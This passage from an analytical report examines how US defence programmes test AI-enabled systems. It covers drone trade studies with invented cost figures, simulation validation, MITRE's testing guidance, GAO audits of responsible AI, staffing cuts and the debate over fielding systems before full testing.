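A recogniser with 95 per cent precision and 70 per cent recall has an F1 score of 0.81, and so does one with 70 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall. But three in ten of the second recogniser's reports are wrong, which could be disastrous if they go straight to the artillery. The department observes that commanders usually do care which of two models with the same F1 score they get, and that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable.

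Thresholds also have faults. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a design with an estimated success rate of 89.9 per cent fails and one with 90.1 passes, although early estimates may be wrong by several points. If the army sets thresholds too high, no design passes. It could use them only for failures that no other strength can excuse, and use weights to choose among the designs that pass. It could then repeat the calculation with different weights and retest rules to see whether the winner changes.

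### Adding simulation to the comparison

Few armies would fly 21,528 patrols to test one drone, so testers would probably run most of the trials in simulation. Each simulated flight costs very little, but the simulation may be expensive to build and validate. The trade study should include that expense in the cost of the designs that need the simulation.

To run the drone's actual software in a simulation, the government has to buy the rights to that software and keep or hire people who can install each new version. A simulation the army has approved for conventional software needs further testing before it can be used with a learned model. The department warns that this work can be expensive and slow, and may not succeed.

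In another invented calculation, a live flight costs $8,000, and a simulation costs $20 million to build and maintain. Testers validate it with 100 live flights in each condition (four conditions for the rules and twelve for the other two designs). It then replaces nine-tenths of the trials, and the cost of running it is negligible. With full retesting, the costs in millions of dollars are:

| Design | Live flights only | Simulation passes validation | Simulation fails validation |
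|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 19.1 | 25.1 | 42.3 |
| Network alone | 172.2 | 46.8 | 201.8 |
| Monitored network | 82.4 | 37.8 | 112.0 |

The simulation costs more than it saves for the written rules, but it saves a lot for both networks and narrows the gap between them from about $90 million to $9 million. A manager who assumes the simulation will work may therefore decide that the monitor is hardly worth the effort. But if the simulation fails validation, the gap is about $90 million again, and the programme has also spent nearly $30 million on a tool it can't use for this purpose. The trade study should include an estimate of how likely the simulation is to fail validation.

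One hundred live flights without a failure show only that the failure rate in that condition is below about 3 per cent, so a claimed rate of 1 per cent still depends on assuming that the simulation matches reality. According to the department, the available methods can't validate a simulation for conditions where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. A simulation validated over desert would therefore give little assurance about how the system would perform over snow.

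Programmes can build several simulations of increasing detail and use the detailed ones to check the simpler, faster ones. The department recommends planning this as early as possible in development, because testers and developers will probably have to build the simulation and the system together.

### MITRE's process for testing AI

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has developed guidance that might help programmes make better forecasts. Its *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) presents a process called SEPTAR, which extends from requirements to the upkeep of a fielded system. The process calls for testers to join before procurement, for early prototypes, and for developers to test the AI model as a subsystem with its own requirements. Besides data and model cards, programmes keep an evaluation card, which records how testers will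 assess the model and what they have found.

One of SEPTAR's three example cases is recognising tanks in images. MITRE notes that testers can score this kind of task against known answers, and that variation between cameras and other sensors tends to create more of the testing work. In the drone's trade study, using three types of camera might therefore add more test conditions than changing the network would.

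Systems with several AI components need more preparation. Reeder (2023) says they need tests of each component, the components together, and the system with its users. Most components also need their own kind of labels in the test data. Dividing the drone's network into modules could make faults easier to find but increase the cost of labelling.

SEPTAR is a list of recommended practices and does not measure anything. Its stated goals are for systems to arrive on time, stay within budget and perform well. In 2023 the Pentagon's developmental test office sought four or five programmes to try it free of charge, starting that May. MITRE's presentations in 2024 and 2025 report no results from these trials. Even good results from five programmes would be hard to interpret without similar programmes that had not used the process to compare them with.

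### The trustworthiness metric

MITRE has since proposed a way to assess how a programme is developing its system. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, describe a "trustworthiness metric" made up of checklists. The test lead completes them with the programme manager and other experts, and each answer leads to a recommendation for the test plan. For instance, testers should test the hardware up to its limits if the programme has defined them, or until it fails if the programme has not.

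The checklist for detailed requirements has 14 items, including whether the requirements cover logging of the system's activity, its operation outside the model's safe limits, and the procedure for replacing a model that needs retraining. If the drone's requirements don't cover the replacement procedure, testers should ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live trials. A forecaster would want to know this early because the demonstration adds an event to the schedule.

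The metric is a checklist that measures the development team's choices and activities, not how the finished system behaves, so a programme could meet every item and still deliver a drone that fails over snow. It also doesn't estimate how many trials a design will need. One item favours interpretable and explainable models without accounting for how much they would reduce performance. A trade study that used the checklist as a score would therefore favour interpretable designs before anyone had weighed interpretability against the success rate.

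The Systems Engineering Research Center says the metric is meant to produce recommendations "rather than a single score". This prevents a high total from hiding a serious weakness, but it gives the manager no figure for ranking three designs. The word "trustworthiness" is also unclear. Pomales and Charnetzki quote a definition that covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which is much narrower than whether a drone is safe and reliable.

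In September 2025 they were still seeking partners to validate the recommendations in pilot projects. A convincing validation would involve applying the checklists to many programmes early on, then checking whether the programmes with better answers had fewer late faults or needed less testing.

### Model-based systems engineering

Engineers who use model-based systems engineering describe a design in linked digital diagrams instead of separate documents. One diagram might show which data pass between the drone's recogniser, route planner and radio, and another might set the permitted range of each output. In *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*, Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) tried this on an autonomous ground vehicle. They added an AI planner to an existing model from the Army Research Laboratory and marked how the planner interacted with the other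 components.

Pomales and colleagues warn that retesting a system every time its AI models change may be expensive or impractical. Their diagrams could help testers choose which tests to repeat. For example, if engineers retrain the drone's recogniser, testers can follow its outputs to the route planner and the reports, without retesting components that receive nothing from it.

The diagrams are less useful for deciding which conditions to repeat. They can show that the route planner depends on the recogniser, but not that the new recogniser is worse over snow. They also omit any dependence that engineers have not noticed. A programme could use them to justify skipping tests of an unconnected component, but not to justify the rule of repeating only a tenth of the network's trials.

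There is little evidence of how much the method saves. *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021) reviewed the literature and found that two-thirds of the claimed benefits rested on perception, without supporting evidence. *MBSE Benchmarking Results* (McDermott, 2020) gives the counts. Of 360 papers that mentioned benefits, 236 reported perceived gains, 27 informally observed gains, and two measured gains. That review covered systems engineering in general. For AI-enabled systems, Pomales and colleagues left it to future work to measure how useful each of their recommendations is to testers.

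## Do test staff get to influence designs in practice?

A forecast of test burden can change a design only if someone with authority over the programme hears it in time and acts on it. American rules provide for testers to advise on requirements and contracts, but nobody appears to have counted how often programme managers follow their advice. The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that testers' early influence is patchy and depends on staff and rules that the Pentagon has been cutting back.

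### Ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the closest thing to a survey of practice. It examines how the Department of Defense carries out "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. In February 2026 the department counted 378 uses of AI. GAO looked more closely at ten, including automatic target recognition and an AI agent.

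The auditors selected one project from each of ten organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, lists these as five armed services, three defence agencies and two military commands. The auditors drew their questions from six tenets in the May 2021 memorandum that also reaffirmed the department's ethical principles. One tenet is that requirements for AI systems should incorporate responsible AI, and another covers testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memorandum has less force than a department instruction (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

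EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives these answers:

| Subject | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said that none matched the tenets |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |

The answer on requirements is ambiguous. KJZZ reports that four officials said their requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which sounds as if the requirements conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes's wording would also fit a project whose requirements left out testing and monitoring, or one that had no written requirements yet. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage. Testers could still fill the gap cheaply in those projects, but not in one where the contractor had already built the system.

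The six officials who had identified risks may have been running the better projects, because finding risks is part of a tester's job. The four who had identified none may have had safe systems or very new ones, or they may have had nobody looking for risks. The answers on monitoring are easier to interpret. If an official does not know whether anyone will monitor a system after deployment, the design may lack the necessary recording equipment, which could be expensive to add later.

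Ten answers cannot show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, four out of ten could reflect a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The projects were not a random sample, so even that range does not apply, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. Any organisation that had a say in the choice would also have had a reason to offer one of its better-run projects. The survey does show that the gaps exist in some projects that the Pentagon knew its auditors would examine.

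The answers also provide little direct evidence of testers' influence. A programme manager could copy a well-worded requirement from another contract without consulting a tester, and a tester could argue unsuccessfully for a monitor. To measure that influence, the auditors would have needed to compare early drafts and designs with later ones and ask who had prompted each change.

Bot Mutiny cites an Air Force response complaining that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A test team would struggle to forecast how much testing such a model needs. The paper also cites a Marine Corps response saying that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. Testers there might have good guidance but be unable to use it where the system runs.

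The National Academies' 2023 study of the Air Force criticised the division between developmental and operational testing. It also recommended that the service appoint a senior officer or civilian to champion AI testing, with the authority and resources to do so, which suggests the committee thought nobody had enough authority or resources at the time. Three years later GAO was still asking Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to define which organisations are responsible for what in AI, though that request covers the whole department and is not specifically about testing.

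### The rules for buying software

Testers can also lose influence because the people planning a programme never come across the rule that gives them that influence. Lugo and Davis (2026) examined this possibility in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* by following an imaginary AI programme and an imaginary conventional one through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. At each point where a programme has to write a document or make a decision, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on matters that AI makes important.

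Early advice matters most in the planning phase, when the programme writes its test strategy, acquisition strategy and software support plan. In the execution phase that follows, developers build, test and release the software in short cycles. If the drone's planners leave retraining out of the test strategy, they may not find out how much retesting it causes until the first new model arrives.

Lugo and Davis found that the rules consistently supported modular development and general cybersecurity, but that guidance was weak or missing on managing training data, tracing how a model was developed, deciding when to retrain it, and dealing with drift. These heavily affect how much testing a learned model needs. Other documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office has to find them and work out how they fit together, and offices interpret them differently.

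The paper lists 20 documents that, as of November 2025, such an office may have to use. Only five are specifically about AI, and they come at the end, among the supplementary guidance. The list omits *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the department issued in 2024 and which tells operational testers to contribute to requirements and contracts for AI. A manager working from a similar list could finish planning without learning that the testers should have seen the request for proposals.

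The programmes were imaginary, so the study cannot show how real managers behave. An experienced manager may invite testers without being told to, and an indifferent one can satisfy a clear rule by inviting them to a single meeting. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and improving its standard documents. Every manager would then at least see the questions about data and retraining at the planning stage.

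### The people available to advise

Fewer people now work in the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees trials that the armed services run, approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It reportedly had 126 authorised civilian posts before, so the order removed about three-quarters of them. The number of people who left may be smaller, since some posts may have been vacant.

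Hegseth's memorandum described the functions to be cut as redundant or not required by law. He had a reasonable point that the services have their own test organisations, which the cut did not abolish. But the central office can compare programmes across services, and it has less reason than a service to want any particular weapon approved. Early advice is also likely to suffer first when staff are short, because the law requires the office to report on finished trials but not to attend meetings about draft requirements.

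Developmental testers probably have more influence on early design. The Pentagon's developmental test office wrote the two 2025 guidebooks on AI and autonomy, so its advice is available to any programme. It is unclear how many programmes the office could advise in person, because comparable staffing figures do not appear to be public.

The Responsible AI Division is part of the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. GAO reports that the division's task was to speed adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By comparison, Lugo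 and Davis put the Pentagon's autonomy and AI portfolio for the 2026 financial year at $13.4 billion.

The division also runs a working council where the services share methods and problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritised other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO they had difficulties during that period that more collaboration could have eased. GAO's survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so most or all of it took place while the council was inactive, and some answers might be better now.

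In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 gives testers less time, because it calls for the department to have the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) in use within 30 days of their public release. It also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including rules on testing.

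Thirty days is too short for testers to change a commercial model, and barely enough to test how people work with it. If a headquarters can run ten realistic planning exercises a day, it would need the whole month to complete the 299 required to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, leaving no time to install the model or repair anything. Testers would have to prepare the exercises, scoring and safeguards before the release, and could then run only the tests that the new model made necessary. A 30-day target therefore makes early test planning more valuable, but also easier to skip.

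The board cannot waive the federal law that requires major weapon programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production. But it can waive most of the rules that bring testers into requirements and contracts, because they are in the department's own manuals. A large programme could therefore keep its final trials but lose the early advice that might have shortened them. Many AI tools do not count as major weapon programmes, so the law may not protect even their final trials. There appears to be no public record of how often the board has waived a testing rule.

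Other parts of the strategy could help testers. GAO notes that the strategy directs the department to use metrics of how new AI affects the mission. Operational testers are well placed to design these metrics because they already measure whether units can do their jobs with a system. The strategy also directs the department to use models without vendor restrictions on lawful military use. This lets forces use a model in more ways, so more uses should be tested.

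Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September 2026 that agencies seemed to be putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. In the same article, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that responsible AI is the same as AI that works in operations, and rejects the idea that adoption and governance conflict.

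### The case for fielding first

Hegseth thinks this puts too much weight on getting a system right beforehand. In a speech in January, he called it unacceptable for staff and committees to take months or years, and argued that the dangers of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Delay causes military harm that test reports usually leave out. While testers improve a new drone, soldiers use the old one or none, and some tanks that the new drone would have found reach their targets. In the invented trade study of three drones, each release of the unmonitored network took about 11 months to test, so an enemy who repaints his vehicles every two months would have repainted them five times before the drone arrived.

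Field use also produces evidence that a test range cannot. An army that flew 200 patrols a day would pass 299 flights in a day and a half, compared with about four weeks on the range. The patrols would also face the real mix of weather, terrain and enemy tricks, not only the conditions that testers thought of.

Engineers can also correct software quickly. The X-62A team changed its code overnight and flew the new version the next morning. If engineers can replace a faulty recogniser within days, it may not be worth taking a year to look for the fault beforehand.

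An example with invented figures shows how strong this case can be. Suppose an army flies 1,000 patrols a month. Its present drone finds the tank on 60 per cent of them, and a new one would find it on 80 per cent, or on 88 per cent after six months of testing before fielding. If the army fields the new drone at once, it gains 200 successful patrols a month for six months, or 1,200 in all. After that, it has 80 fewer successful patrols a month than if it had waited, until engineers make the same improvements in the field. It would take 15 months to lose the whole gain, so fielding first is better unless the improvements take more than 21 months from the day the drone enters service.

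Twenty-one months is ample time to change a threshold or retrain a model. If the fault is in the airframe or the computer and takes three years to fix, the same calculation favours waiting. The calculation also counts only tanks found. If the untested drone sends the coordinates of a bus to the artillery, a later software update cannot undo the harm to the passengers, and it is not obvious that any number of successful patrols would make up for it.

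### What a later update cannot repair

Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how quickly and cheaply an army can reverse each design choice after fielding:

| Fault found after fielding | What repairing it involves |
|---|---|
| Alerts appear too often | Change a threshold and rerun the stored images |
| The recogniser misses a new type of tank | Collect images, retrain the model and retest it |
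| The drone has no room for a recorder | Modify or replace the hardware in every drone |
| One network turns images directly into steering commands | Split the design, retrain both parts and repeat the trials |
| The army has no right to see the training data | Negotiate with a supplier that no longer has a competitor |

The case for putting speed first is strong for the first two rows and weak for the others. This suggests having testers concentrate their early effort on the hardware, the architecture and the contract, and leaving thresholds and training to be improved in service.

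The argument from field evidence also depends on testers having got some of what they wanted in those early choices. Engineers can find out that a drone missed a tank only if the drone kept a sample of its images, someone checks them, and the contract lets the army see the model's outputs. Otherwise, the 200 patrols a day would produce few usable results. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously, so it is hard to rely on field use to find the faults in those systems.

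Fitting recording equipment early also costs money, and an army may never need it. Suppose a recorder adds $300 to each drone if designers include it from the start, and $2,500 if a depot has to fit it later and recheck the aircraft. For 4,000 drones, that comes to $1.2 million early or $10 million later. Including the recorders from the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above 12 per cent. Testers who ask for every possible instrument without making this kind of estimate give managers a reason to dismiss them as a source of delay.

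Frequent replacement also weakens field evidence. If a headquarters adopts a new commercial model every three months, most of its experience is with models it no longer uses. Some lessons carry over, such as which documents confuse every model, but a new model may not match the low error rate of the old one. Even the X-62A's rapid updates depended on its safety pilots, and most systems that adopt AI quickly will have no comparable safeguard unless somebody designs one in.

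### Cost and schedule data

Neither side appears to have data that would settle the argument for AI. Nobody seems to have published the ideal comparison, which would record delays, repairs and failures in similar programmes, some with testers involved from the first draft and some without.

Speed-first advocates can point to Hegseth's memorandum, which estimated that shrinking the operational test office would save more than $300 million a year. The estimate does not include the cost of any faults that the missing staff would have caught, which cannot be read from a budget.

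Data on weapons in general tend to support earlier testing, though not conclusively. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO reported that programmes blamed part of their delays on problems discovered during test and evaluation. It argued that testers, who now mostly react to finished work, could help programmes deliver faster by informing them earlier. Someone who puts speed first could instead conclude that tests cause delay. Because a fault exists whether or not a test reveals it, GAO's reading is more convincing for serious faults than for minor ones that a unit could have lived with.

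Both sides can also draw on the record of conventional programmes. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) finds that the costliest weapon programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990 and often failed to deliver a usable capability. Hegseth's supporters can fairly question what oversight achieved. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that the Pentagon could deliver faster by requiring mature technology, and a programme has to test a technology to know that it is mature. Neither report isolates the effect of involving testers early, and most of the weapons they cover are not built around a learned model.

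In April 2026 GAO reported that officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to share what they had learned from buying AI, because their policies did not require them to record it. GAO's examples of what they could have shared included contract terms on data rights and testing requirements. A programme manager who agreed to a tester's request last year may therefore have left the next manager no record of whether it saved or lost money.
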